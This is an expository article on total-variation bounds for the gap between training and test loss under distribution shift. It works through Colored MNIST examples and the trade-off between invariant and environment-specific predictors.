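# Total-variation bounds on the gap between training and test loss, and what they imply for invariant risk

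## Risk, environments and total variation distance

People usually train a machine-learning model on data from one setting and then use it in another. If the settings differ, the model's error can rise, even if it fitted the training data well. Total-variation bounds, which come from statistical learning theory, are upper limits on that rise. The simplest form multiplies the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, by the range over which the model's loss can vary. Sharper versions replace the range with something specific to the model. The bounds are relevant to deciding whether to train a predictor that ignores whatever changes between settings, which gives up information in exchange for stability.

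### Environments, risk and the gap

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who trains a spam filter on a corporate mailbox and then imports its settings into the mail program on a personal computer. The filter learned almost entirely from professional correspondence. Personal mail has different contents and attachments and more varied addresses, so the filter will probably mark some of it as spam.

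Each mailbox is an *environment*, a setting with its own probability distribution over inputs (here, messages) and labels (spam or not spam). Many papers call an environment a domain, the training environment the source and the test environment the target. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) addresses the common case where labelled examples are plentiful in the source and scarce or absent in the target.

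Write $h$ for a predictor and $\ell(h(x),y)$ for its loss on an input $x$ with true label $y$. The 0–1 loss, for instance, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of $h$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss under that environment's distribution $P_e$:

$$R_e(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,\ell(h(x),y).$$

With the 0–1 loss, risk is the error rate over an unlimited supply of messages. The *environment gap* is a predictor's test risk minus its training risk. If the filter misclassifies 2% of work mail and 15% of personal mail, the gap is 0.13. The gap is negative when the test environment is easier.

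Nobody observes a risk directly. What a developer sees is the *empirical risk* $\hat R$, the average loss on the $m$ examples at hand, and this differs from the true risk because those examples are only a sample. The distance from the developer's figure to the performance at home therefore has two parts:

$$R_{\text{test}}(h)-\hat R_{\text{train}}(h)=\underbrace{R_{\text{test}}(h)-R_{\text{train}}(h)}_{\text{environment gap}}+\underbrace{R_{\text{train}}(h)-\hat R_{\text{train}}(h)}_{\text{finite-sample error}}.$$

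More data from the training environment shrinks only the finite-sample error. A classical result, which Redko and colleagues restate, bounds this error by a quantity that depends on $m$ and on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the set of predictors. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the predictors can label in every possible way. It is 10 for linear classifiers on nine features, so at 95% confidence the bound is about 0.067 with 100,000 training messages and about 0.008 with ten million. For a given filter, the extra messages do not change the gap of 0.13.

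### Total variation distance

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions over the same outcomes. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "the message is spam and has an attachment". The *total variation distance* (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. An equivalent formula adds up the differences outcome by outcome and halves the total:

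$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|,$$

with an integral over densities in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. To see that the two agree, let $A$ be the set of outcomes to which $Q$ gives more probability than $P$. No event separates the distributions by more than $A$ does, since adding an outcome from outside it cannot raise $Q(A)-P(A)$ and removing one from inside lowers it. (Events that favour $P$ do no better, by the same argument.) And because both distributions sum to 1, whatever $Q$ has in excess on $A$ it must lack elsewhere. The summed absolute difference counts that amount twice, hence the half.

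The TV between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time is 0.3. A single toss has four events: heads, tails, either and neither. The coins' probabilities differ by 0.3 for heads and for tails and are equal for the other two events, so the largest difference is 0.3. The sum gives the same answer, (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

TV is also the smallest achievable probability that an outcome drawn from $P$ differs from one drawn from $Q$, when the two draws may be linked in any way that leaves each with its proper distribution. For the coins, one can toss the fair one, keep every head, and turn 60% of the tails into heads. The result is heads 80% of the time, as required, and differs from the original toss 30% of the time.

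Papers disagree about the factor of one half, and anyone comparing bounds has to check it. Redko and colleagues treat "$L^1$-distance" and "total variation distance" as two names for twice the quantity above, so that their largest possible value is 2. *Total variation error bounds for Schrödinger-Föllmer samplers* (2026) also has the larger version, in a less obvious form: the largest difference in average value for any function that stays between −1 and 1. With the coins, a function equal to 1 on heads and −1 on tails averages 0 under the fair coin and 0.6 under the other. Putting the doubled distance into a formula meant for the halved one makes a bound looser than it need be. The opposite slip can make it false. From here on, TV is the version that runs from 0 to 1. (The phrase "total variation" also names a property of a single function, the sum of its rises and falls, which is a different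 thing.)

Redko and colleagues point out that finite samples are not enough to estimate TV between arbitrary distributions. Two samples of photographs will normally have no picture in common, even if they come from one camera on one afternoon, so comparing the samples directly would give a distance of 1.

### The basic inequality

Suppose the loss always lies between $a$ and $a+B$, so that its range is $B$. For the 0–1 loss $B$ is 1. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution, both over pairs $z=(x,y)$ of input and label, and write $f(z)$ for the loss of a fixed predictor on $z$. Then

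$$|R_{\text{test}}(h)-R_{\text{train}}(h)|\le B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The proof starts from the definition of risk:

$$R_{\text{test}}(h)-R_{\text{train}}(h)=\sum_z f(z)\,\bigl(Q(z)-P(z)\bigr).$$

Both distributions sum to 1, so the differences $Q(z)-P(z)$ sum to 0, and subtracting the constant $a$ from the loss leaves the total unchanged:

$$=\sum_z \bigl(f(z)-a\bigr)\bigl(Q(z)-P(z)\bigr).$$

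Now drop every term in which $Q(z)\le P(z)$. Each of these multiplies a number that is at least zero by a number that is at most zero, so dropping them cannot lower the sum. The terms that remain run over the set $A$ where $Q(z)>P(z)$, and there $f(z)-a$ is at most $B$:

$$\le B\sum_{z\in A}\bigl(Q(z)-P(z)\bigr)=B\,\bigl(Q(A)-P(A)\bigr)=B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives the same limit on the difference in the other direction, which completes the proof.

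The inequality appears in the literature in several forms. *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020) states it for quantities between 0 and 1, where $B$ is 1. Younes, in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), calls $B$ the maximal oscillation of a function. In *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), the quantity lies between $-M$ and $M$ and the bound is $2M\cdot\mathrm{TV}$, which agrees because the range is then $2M$. But most losses are never negative, and for a loss between 0 and $M$ this bound is twice as large as necessary, because its proof replaces every absolute value by $M$ without first subtracting a constant.

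No tighter bound holds without further knowledge of the predictor. For any $P$ and $Q$, a loss equal to $a+B$ on the set $A$ and to $a$ everywhere else makes every step of the proof hold with equality. For example, suppose a predictor trained on the fair coin always predicts "tails" and is then tested on the coin that favours heads. Its error rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the gap of 0.3 is exactly the TV. A tighter bound therefore requires facts about the predictor, above all its *sensitivity*, which is how much its loss can change when only the variables whose relation to the label differs between environments change. A predictor with zero sensitivity still has at least the *irreducible invariant risk*, which is the lowest risk that any predictor without those variables can reach.

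A small TV guarantees a small gap, but a large TV does not imply a large gap, since a predictor may do equally well on everything that changed. An observed gap also gives a lower bound on the TV. The spam filter's gap of 0.13, for example, shows that the TV between the two mailboxes is at least 0.13. When the TV is 1, the right-hand side equals $B$, the whole range of the loss. For a loss that starts at zero, the bound is then *vacuous*, meaning that it is no smaller than the largest possible loss and so excludes nothing. Losses without an upper limit, such as the hinge loss $\max(0,1-y\,h(x))$ when $h(x)$ can take any value, have no finite $B$, so the inequality does not apply to them unless the loss is capped or the predictions are restricted.

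### Processed data and Kullback-Leibler divergence

A model computes features from its input before it predicts, and these features are its *representation*. Computing them cannot increase TV. By the *data processing inequality*, for any function $g$, the distance between the distributions of $g(z)$ in the two environments is at most the distance between the distributions of $z$. Every event about $g(z)$ is also an event about $z$, namely the set of outcomes that $g$ maps into it, so the maximum for $g(z)$ is taken over a subset of the events for $z$. The inequality also holds if $g$ adds randomness, as long as it does so by the same rule in both environments. The probability that a given $z$ ends up in a given event is then a function of $z$ with values between 0 and 1, so the result follows from the basic inequality with $B=1$.

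Processing the outcomes can reduce TV a lot or not at all. Suppose we toss each coin twice. The probability of two heads is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.64 for the other, and no event separates the coins more, so TV is 0.39. If an observer records only the first toss, TV falls to 0.3. If the observer records only the number of heads, TV stays at 0.39, because the order of the tosses carries no information about which coin is in use. A function that sends every outcome to the same value reduces TV to 0, but its output is useless for prediction.

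TV is often hard to compute when outcomes have many parts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)},$$

is easier to handle, because for independent parts it simply adds up. *Pinsker's inequality* connects the two:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

Pinsker's inequality can be proved by recording only whether $z$ falls in the event $A$ that maximizes $P(A)-Q(A)$. The result is a coin flip with heads probability $p=P(A)$ under $P$ and $q=Q(A)$ under $Q$. A short integration shows that the KL divergence between these two coin flips is at least $2(p-q)^2$, which equals $2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$. Processing cannot increase KL divergence, so the same lower bound holds for $P$ and $Q$.

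KL divergence is not symmetric, and one may use whichever order gives the smaller bound. For the fair and the 80% coin, the two orders give 0.223 and 0.193. Pinsker's inequality turns these into bounds of 0.334 and 0.310, both close to the true TV of 0.3. The bound is looser over large distances. If a feature has a bell-shaped (normal) distribution and its mean moves by one standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.5 and the bound is 0.5, but the true TV is 0.38. If sixteen independent features all move by that much, the KL divergence is 8 and the bound is 2, which is useless because TV never exceeds 1. The looseness of the inequality is only part of the problem here, because moderate changes in many features add up to two distributions that hardly overlap, with a true TV of about 0.95.

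### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors either as the distribution of inputs times that of labels given an input, or as the distribution of labels times that of inputs given a label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, bases its definitions of distribution shift on these factorizations. In each kind of shift, one factor changes and the other stays fixed.

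| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Distribution of inputs | Labels given an input | A camera's pictures come out darker, with the same objects in them |
| Label shift | Distribution of labels | Inputs given a label | Spam rises from 20% to 50% of mail, and each kind of message reads as before |
| Changed relation (concept shift or concept drift) | Labels given an input | Distribution of inputs | The mailbox is the same, but the task is now to find hoaxes instead of spam |

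The camera example follows *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), which uses contrast and brightness to illustrate covariate shift, and the hoax example comes from Redko and colleagues. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes a changed relation between input and label as perhaps the hardest of these shifts to adapt to, because a supervised model is trained to estimate that relation.

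The basic inequality uses the TV between the joint distributions, which simplifies in each pure case. Under covariate shift it equals the TV between the two input distributions. Under label shift it equals the TV between the label distributions, so the rise in spam gives 0.3, and no filter's error rate can change by more than 30 percentage points. When only the relation between inputs and labels changes, it equals the TV between the old and new label distributions for each input, averaged over inputs. Suppose every message has one definite label, and the hoax rule changes the label of one message in ten. The joint TV is then 0.1 while the TV between the inputs is 0, so a developer who monitored only the incoming messages would not detect the change. Most real shifts combine these kinds. For example, the personal mailbox receives different messages from the corporate one, and probably a different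 share of spam.

The kinds of shift are hard to separate when the training and test inputs do not overlap. Measuring a change in the relation between inputs and labels requires comparing the labels that the same input receives in both environments, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) argues that this comparison is ill-defined for an input that occurs in only one of them. The paper instead uses optimal transport, which pairs training inputs with test inputs so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, then compares the label distributions within each pair and averages the results. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) builds its definition on the same pairing. TV between joint distributions is defined without any pairing, but it ignores how near two inputs are. If every picture from the new camera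 is slightly darker than the darkest one in the training set, TV is 1 and the basic inequality is vacuous, even though a person would label the old and new pictures in the same way and a good classifier might too.

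## Colored MNIST: shift, sensitivity and the risk that remains

For a given loss range, the basic inequality gives every predictor the same limit, even if one loses most of its accuracy in the new environment and another keeps it. Colored MNIST, a small artificial dataset, shows how two such predictors differ. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) created it by colouring images from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, red or green. The paper sets every probability in the dataset, so anyone can compute the exact risk of a simple rule and compare it with the bound.

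### How the images get their labels and colours

Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the preliminary label 1. Flipping this label with probability 0.25 gives the label that the model has to predict. Images with label 1 are then coloured red and images with label 0 green, except that each image gets the other colour with a certain probability. Only this last probability differs between environments. It is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

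During training, colour predicts the label better than shape does. Colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time, whereas a person who reads every digit perfectly would be right only 75% of the time because of the label flips. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Without the label flips, shape alone would determine the label and a model would gain nothing from colour.

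Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each image to two bits, and the calculations below do the same. Let $C$ be the digit bit (low or high), $S$ the colour bit and $Y$ the label, with both labels equally common. $C$ is a stable variable, since it agrees with $Y$ with probability 0.75 in every environment, whereas $S$ is environment-specific. A real network has to extract both bits from pixels, and the two-bit version leaves out the error from extracting them incorrectly.

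Colour is environment-specific because its relation to the label changes between environments. A change in how often each colour appears would not be enough. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a variant of the dataset in which the environments contain different selections of images, but the probability of each label given the full coloured image stays fixed. Under this covariate shift, the best way to use shape and colour together is the same in every environment. In the original dataset, a red image has label 1 with probability 0.85 in the pooled training data and 0.10 at test.

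### A bound that includes sensitivity

Let $P$ be the training distribution over $(C,S,Y)$ and $Q$ the test distribution. In these symbols, the sensitivity of a predictor $h$ is

$$\lambda(h)=\max_{c,y}\Bigl[\max_s \ell(h(c,s),y)-\min_s \ell(h(c,s),y)\Bigr].$$

The bound derived here needs nothing except the basic inequality, applied twice. Imagine a third distribution, which takes $(C,Y)$ from the test environment and then draws $S$ given $(C,Y)$ as in training. Going through it splits the environment gap into two sums:

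$$R_{\text{test}}(h)-R_{\text{train}}(h)=\sum_{c,y}Q(c,y)\sum_s \ell\,\bigl[Q(s|c,y)-P(s|c,y)\bigr]+\sum_{c,y}\bigl[Q(c,y)-P(c,y)\bigr]\sum_s P(s|c,y)\,\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is short for $\ell(h(c,s),y)$. In the first sum, $c$ and $y$ stay put while $s$ varies, so the loss has a range of at most $\lambda(h)$. The basic inequality limits the inner sum to $\lambda(h)$ times the TV between the two distributions of $S$ given that $c$ and $y$. The second sum compares the average of one function under two distributions of $(C,Y)$, and that function has a range of at most $B$. Together,

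$$|R_{\text{test}}(h)-R_{\text{train}}(h)|\le\lambda(h)\cdot\delta+B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P_{C,Y},Q_{C,Y}),$$

where $\delta$ is the TV of $S$ given $(C,Y)$, averaged over the pairs $(c,y)$ as they occur at test.

If the relation between the stable variables and the label really is the same in both environments, the last term becomes simpler. Write $\pi(y|c)$ for the common value of $P(y|c)$ and $Q(y|c)$. Then

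$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{C,Y},Q_{C,Y})=\tfrac12\sum_{c}|P(c)-Q(c)|\sum_y\pi(y|c)=\mathrm{TV}(P_C,Q_C),$$

because the label probabilities for each $c$ sum to 1. What remains is a change in how often the various values of $C$ occur, which a developer can look for without any test labels.

The new bound can be smaller than the basic inequality's when the predictor responds weakly to $S$. When the predictor's sensitivity equals $B$, the basic inequality is at least as good, because the TV of the whole triple $(C,S,Y)$ never exceeds $\delta+\mathrm{TV}(P_{C,Y},Q_{C,Y})$ and can be smaller.

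### Two rules on the same data

When the two training environments are pooled in equal parts, colour disagrees with the label at a rate of 0.15, against 0.90 at test, so $\delta=0.75$. The distribution of $(C,Y)$ does not change. We consider one rule that predicts the label from colour alone and another that predicts it from the digit alone, both scored with the 0–1 loss.

| | Colour rule | Digit rule |
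|---|---|---|
| Training risk, pooled | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Test risk | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| True environment gap | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 0 |
| Limit from the sensitivity bound | 0.75 | 0 |
| Limit from the basic inequality | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For the colour rule, both bounds are exact. For the digit rule, the basic inequality allows the error rate to rise from 25% to 100%, although it actually stays at 25%. A better estimate of TV would not tighten this bound, because the two distributions really are 0.75 apart. The inequality does not take into account that the digit rule does not use colour, whose relationship to the label changed.

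Training on the pooled data also favours the colour rule. Even when the digit and the colour indicate different labels, the colour is more often right, so no rule based on both bits has a training risk below 0.15. Arjovsky and colleagues found the same tendency in real networks, whose test accuracy fell below chance when they were trained only to minimise average training error.

Most models have a sensitivity between these extremes. Kamath and colleagues work out the predictor that minimises squared error on the pooled environments, with labels of −1 and 1 and the loss $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$. Its output is 0.89 when digit and colour both point to label 1 and −0.31 when only the digit does. The other two outputs are the same numbers with the signs reversed. These outputs give a training risk of 0.218 and a test risk of 0.985, a gap of 0.767. The predictor's loss has a range of 1.78, so the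 basic inequality limits the gap to 1.33. Changing the colour alone can change the loss by at most 1.54, which lowers the limit to 1.16.

That is still about 1.5 times the true gap, because $\lambda(h)$ is a worst case over all images. The same proof gives a sharper first term, $\sum_{c,y}Q(c,y)\,\lambda(c,y)\,\delta(c,y)$, if each combination $(c,y)$ keeps its own sensitivity $\lambda(c,y)$. Colour can change the loss by 0.85 on the three quarters of images whose digit agrees with the label and by 1.54 on the others. The average is 1.02, which multiplied by 0.75 gives the exact gap, 0.767. The sharper term is useful for a model that uses the environment-specific variables only in hard cases. If a classifier predicts from colour on one image in ten, chosen without regard to colour or label, and from the digit on the rest, its worst-case sensitivity is 1 but its average sensitivity is 0.1,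 and its gap is 0.075.

### The break-even shift

The digit rule has no gap, but its training risk is higher than the colour rule's. If colour disagrees with the label at rate $\beta$ in a new environment, the colour rule's risk there is $\beta$ and the digit rule's is 0.25. The colour rule is better as long as $\beta$ is below 0.25, meaning the disagreement rate has risen by less than 0.10 from the training mix.

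The same calculation works for any predictor $h$ that uses environment-specific variables. Write $R_{\text{inv}}$ for the irreducible invariant risk, and suppose that the distribution of $(C,Y)$ does not change. The test risk of $h$ is at most $R_{\text{train}}(h)+\lambda(h)\,\delta$, so $h$ is certain to beat every invariant predictor (one that does without those variables) whenever $\delta$ is smaller than

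$$\delta^*=\frac{R_{\text{inv}}-R_{\text{train}}(h)}{\lambda(h)}.$$

For the colour rule this is $(0.25-0.15)/1=0.10$. Ignoring colour gives a lower test error only if the shift from the training mix exceeds 0.10. A larger shift does not guarantee a lower error, because TV measures the size of a shift but not its direction. For example, if colour agreed perfectly with the label in the new environment, $\delta$ would be 0.15, but the colour rule would make no errors.

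Using colour less often does not move the break-even point. The classifier that uses colour on one image in ten has a training risk of 0.24, which is 0.01 below the digit rule's. Its advantage over the digit rule and its average sensitivity are both a tenth of the colour rule's, so the break-even shift is still 0.01/0.1 = 0.10. Someone who expects shifts below 0.10 should therefore use colour on every image, at least if only average error matters, and someone who expects harmful shifts above 0.10 should not use it at all. Using colour on only some images makes sense mainly as a hedge.

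If $(C,Y)$ also changes, with a TV of $\tau$, the test risk of $h$ could be $B\tau$ higher than calculated above, and the risk of the best invariant predictor could be $B\tau$ lower. The guarantee then requires $\lambda(h)\,\delta$ to stay below $R_{\text{inv}}-R_{\text{train}}(h)-2B\tau$. For the colour rule, a $\tau$ of 0.05 reduces this margin to zero.

Someone choosing from the training data alone would keep colour, because the colour rule beats the digit rule in both training environments. Each of these is only 0.05 away from the pooled mix, half the break-even shift. The case for the digit rule depends on a belief about environments that nobody has sampled. The difference between the training environments shows that the relation between colour and label can change, but not by how much.

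### Changing the mix of environments

Sometimes a model meets no new environment, only the old ones in new proportions. A hospital network, for example, may close one clinic and expand another. Let $w_e$ be the share of environment $e$ in the training data and $v_e$ its share in use. The risk under a mix is the weighted average of the risks in the separate environments, so

$$R_v(h)-R_w(h)=\sum_e (v_e-w_e)\,R_e(h).$$

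This has the same form as the sum in the proof of the basic inequality, with environments in place of outcomes and risks in place of losses. The same steps give

$$|R_v(h)-R_w(h)|\le\mathrm{TV}(v,w)\cdot\Bigl[\max_e R_e(h)-\min_e R_e(h)\Bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the range of the predictor's risk across environments. It is never larger than $B$ and often far smaller, since a model that is completely right on some images and completely wrong on others may still have similar error rates in every environment. A developer with labelled data from each environment can estimate this range without deciding which variables are stable.

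The colour rule's risk is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other, a range of 0.1. If all future images come from the environment with the 0.2 rate, the TV between the pooled training mix and the future mix is 0.5. The bound is then 0.05, which is exactly the increase in risk from 0.15 to 0.20. No reweighting of the two environments can increase the risk by more than this. Including the test environment widens the range to 0.8. Moving from the pooled training mix to the test environment alone gives a TV of 1, so the bound is 0.8, slightly above the true gap of 0.75. The digit rule's range is 0 with or without the test environment.

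The jump from 0.1 to 0.8 shows the bound's main weakness in practice. The bound holds only for the environments on the list, and a range measured on the training environments can't be assumed to cover a missing one. Estimating sensitivity for unseen environments needs further assumptions, such as a link between the environments seen and those to come. Given a guess about the future, we can still use the bound to make a decision. If a share $q$ of future images comes from the reversed environment and the rest from the training mix, the colour rule's risk is $0.15+0.75q$, which stays below 0.25 as long as $q$ is less than about 13%.

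### What the irreducible invariant risk depends on

The digit rule's 25% error is irreducible only in a limited sense. More data cannot lower it, and neither can a larger model, as long as the predictor has no access to colour. With the 0–1 loss, the best an invariant predictor can do is to choose the likelier label for each value of $C$, which gives

$$R_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-\max_y P(y|C)\bigr].$$

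In Colored MNIST, the larger of the two probabilities is always 0.75. If the designers had flipped 10% of the labels instead of 25%, the irreducible invariant risk would be 0.10, and the digit rule would beat the colour rule even on the pooled training data.

The risk of the best invariant predictor also depends on the loss. With half the squared error and labels of −1 and 1, Kamath and colleagues obtain a risk of 0.375 for this predictor, which outputs 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the digit. With the logarithmic loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label), its risk is 0.562. A model that ignores the image scores 0.5 on both the 0–1 loss and half the squared error, and 0.693 on the logarithmic loss. Calculating any break-even shift therefore requires both risks and the sensitivity to come from the same loss.

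The irreducible invariant risk can also differ between environments, even when the predictor uses only stable variables. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with an input that takes the values −1, 0 and 1. The input's relation to the label is the same in every environment, but the frequency of 0 varies. An input of 0 carries no information about the label, so environments with more zeros are harder. The invariant predictor $0.3x$ has risk $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ sets the frequency of zeros.

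The second term of the bound covers this, but loosely. Changing $\theta$ by $\Delta$ moves the input distribution by a TV of $2\Delta$. The loss has a range of 0.6, so the second term allows a gap of $1.2\,\Delta$, about thirteen times the true gap of $0.09\,\Delta$. When $P(Y|C)$ is fixed and the predictor is invariant, one can tighten the bound by averaging the loss over the labels first and replacing $B$ with the range of that average across values of $C$. Here the average loss is 0.5 at zero and 0.455 elsewhere, and multiplying the range of 0.045 by $2\Delta$ gives exactly the true gap. By the same argument, the digit rule on Colored MNIST keeps its 25% error even if high digits become much more common at test time, because it is wrong equally often on low and high digits.

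The set of environments determines which variables count as stable. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the average label given its causes stay the same across environments, and they let the noise around that average vary. With a two-valued label, the average determines the whole distribution, but with a numerical label the distribution can still change. In their opening example, $Y$ equals an input $X_1$ plus normally distributed noise, whose variance is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Predicting $X_1$ is the best invariant rule in both, yet its mean squared error doubles from the first to the second. Sensitivity is zero throughout, so the gap comes entirely from the change in the distribution of $(C,Y)$.

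A change in the noise of a binary label is more serious. Suppose label noise in Colored MNIST flips 40% of labels at test instead of 25%. The TV of $C$ is still 0, but the TV of $(C,Y)$ is 0.15, and the digit rule's risk rises by exactly that amount. $C$ is no longer stable, and without further information no method based on $C$ could have avoided this increase.

*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) studies what remains possible in such cases. Its method needs unlabelled inputs from the test environment and a variable $X_2$ whose average, given the label and the remaining inputs, is the same in every environment. Suppose that for a certain input this average is 2 when the label is 1 and 0 when it is not. If the average in the test data is 0.6 for that input, the label must be 1 in 30% of such cases. The general method solves the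 same kind of equation for each input, using as many such variables as the number of labels requires. It replaces the assumption that $P(Y|C)$ is fixed with an assumption about $X_2$, which a developer without test labels also cannot check directly.

### Averaging over environments

A predictor can also keep the environment-specific variables and predict as well as possible without knowing which environment it is in. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) takes this approach. Its analysis has a different irreducible term, which is easy to confuse with the irreducible invariant risk.

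They assume that environments come at random from some population. For a predictor $q(y|x)$, which sees the whole input $x$ but not the environment $e$, they define an environment-average risk, the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities in each environment to the predicted ones. It splits as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{e,x}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|x,e)\,\|\,q(y|x)\bigr)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x)\bigr)+\mathbb{E}_{e,x}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|x,e)\,\|\,p(y|x)\bigr).$$

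The proof writes the left-hand side as an average of $\ln\,[p(y|x,e)/q(y|x)]$, then multiplies and divides inside the logarithm by $p(y|x)$, the label probability averaged over the environments that $x$ might have come from. This splits the left-hand side into the average of $\ln\,[p(y|x)/q(y|x)]$, which is zero if $q$ equals $p(y|x)$, and the average of $\ln\,[p(y|x,e)/p(y|x)]$, which doesn't contain $q$ and so doesn't depend on the choice of predictor.

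That last term is the extra loss from not knowing the environment. The irreducible invariant risk is the total error of a predictor that ignores colour, including error from the flipped labels. With a single environment, Slavutsky and Blei's term is zero, while a predictor that uses only the digit is still wrong 25% of the time. The lowest possible logarithmic loss on the two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows how both quantities behave with more environments.

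| Equally likely environments (rate at which colour disagrees with the label) | Digit, colour and environment known | Digit and colour known | Only the digit known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.346 | 0.354 | 0.562 |
| 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.323 | 0.547 | 0.562 |

Slavutsky and Blei's irreducible term is the difference between the first two columns of losses. It is less than 0.01 for the two training environments and 0.224 once the reversed environment makes up a third of the population. The digit-only figure does not change. The difference between the last two columns is how much discarding colour increases the loss on average, and it falls from 0.208 to 0.015. Even with a complete reversal in one environment out of three, the best averaging predictor has a slight advantage. It cannot do worse on average, because a predictor with both bits can ignore one of them, but an advantage of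 0.015 would seldom be worth the risk of having the proportions wrong.

Slavutsky and Blei call the error from discarding information the risk induced by the representation, and add two further sources of error, a restricted family of predictors and a finite sample. They also give a condition for when to keep environment-dependent information. A richer representation preserves more information about the label given the environment, but it also adds to the label's dependence on the environment given the representation. Keeping the information is better than removing it when the added information exceeds the added dependence. On Colored MNIST with only the two training environments, the added information is large and the added dependence is close to zero.

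The difficulty is that $p(y|x)$ refers to all environments that might occur, not just those in the training data. The optimal predictor for the first row of the table has a logarithmic loss of 1.38 in the reversed environment, twice that of a model that always answers "50%". Slavutsky and Blei try to account for unobserved environments with a statistical model in which each environment has its own random amount, added to the score of every input. These amounts follow a normal distribution whose spread is determined by the training data, and the final prediction averages over that distribution. Such a model can describe hospitals that diagnose a disease more or less readily, but it can't represent a colour whose meaning reverses, because the added amount is the same for red and green images.

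Their own version of Colored MNIST is milder than the original. Colour is slightly associated with whether the digit is even or odd, and in one set of environments it also directly raises or lowers the probability of label 1 by an amount $r$. In training $r$ is 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20, and at test it can be 0 or negative. They report that their method comes closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment. Even the relation between parity and label is not strictly stable here, because it includes a quarter of $r$. Changing $r$ from 0.20 to −0.20 therefore moves the label probability for even digits by 0.10. Methods that require exact invariance can use little in such data, so the comparison favours the averaging method.

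### Keeping unstable features when shifts are small

Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its highest risk over all the environments they consider possible. The digit rule does much better by that standard, with a risk of 0.25 against at least 0.90 for the color rule. But few applications encounter only the worst environment, and a developer who cares about average risk faces a trade-off.

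Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, analyse this trade-off for linear models with normally distributed variables. They prove that a stable predictor has the same mean squared error in every environment. A predictor that also uses an unstable relation has lower error within an interval around the training environment, but its error grows quickly outside that interval. The best predictor for each environment would need to know how strong the unstable relation is there. Its error equals the stable predictor's when that strength is zero and approaches zero as the relation grows stronger. Colored MNIST behaves in much the same way. If colour disagrees with the label half the time, it is useless and the digit rule is optimal. If colour always disagrees with the label, predicting the opposite of the colour would be perfect, and the digit rule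 would be 25 percentage points less accurate.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested how uncertainty about the future affects the choice of predictor by drawing possible test environments from normal distributions centred on the training environment, where the strength of the unstable relation was 5. The unstable predictor performed better on average when the standard deviation was below about 3.1, which was true of two thirds of the distributions they tried, but its maximum error was worse for all of them.

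They found the same pattern in hourly bicycle rentals, where they trained on one season and tested on the other three. The unstable model used all the weather variables and the stable one only humidity and wind speed. The unstable model had the lower average squared error in the test seasons, 51 against 58, but its errors spread over a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model. However, four seasons is a small number of environments, and the procedure that picked the stable variables had access to held-out data from all of them, which a developer facing an unknown environment would not have.

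How much a large error matters depends on the application. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the training hospital because asthmatic patients were more likely to go straight to intensive care. The model was meant to decide whom to admit, so it would have rated these patients as low-risk even though their survival had depended on that care. A few points of average accuracy don't make up for such errors. They may be worth having for a bicycle company, where errors in an unusual season would leave some bicycles in the wrong places.

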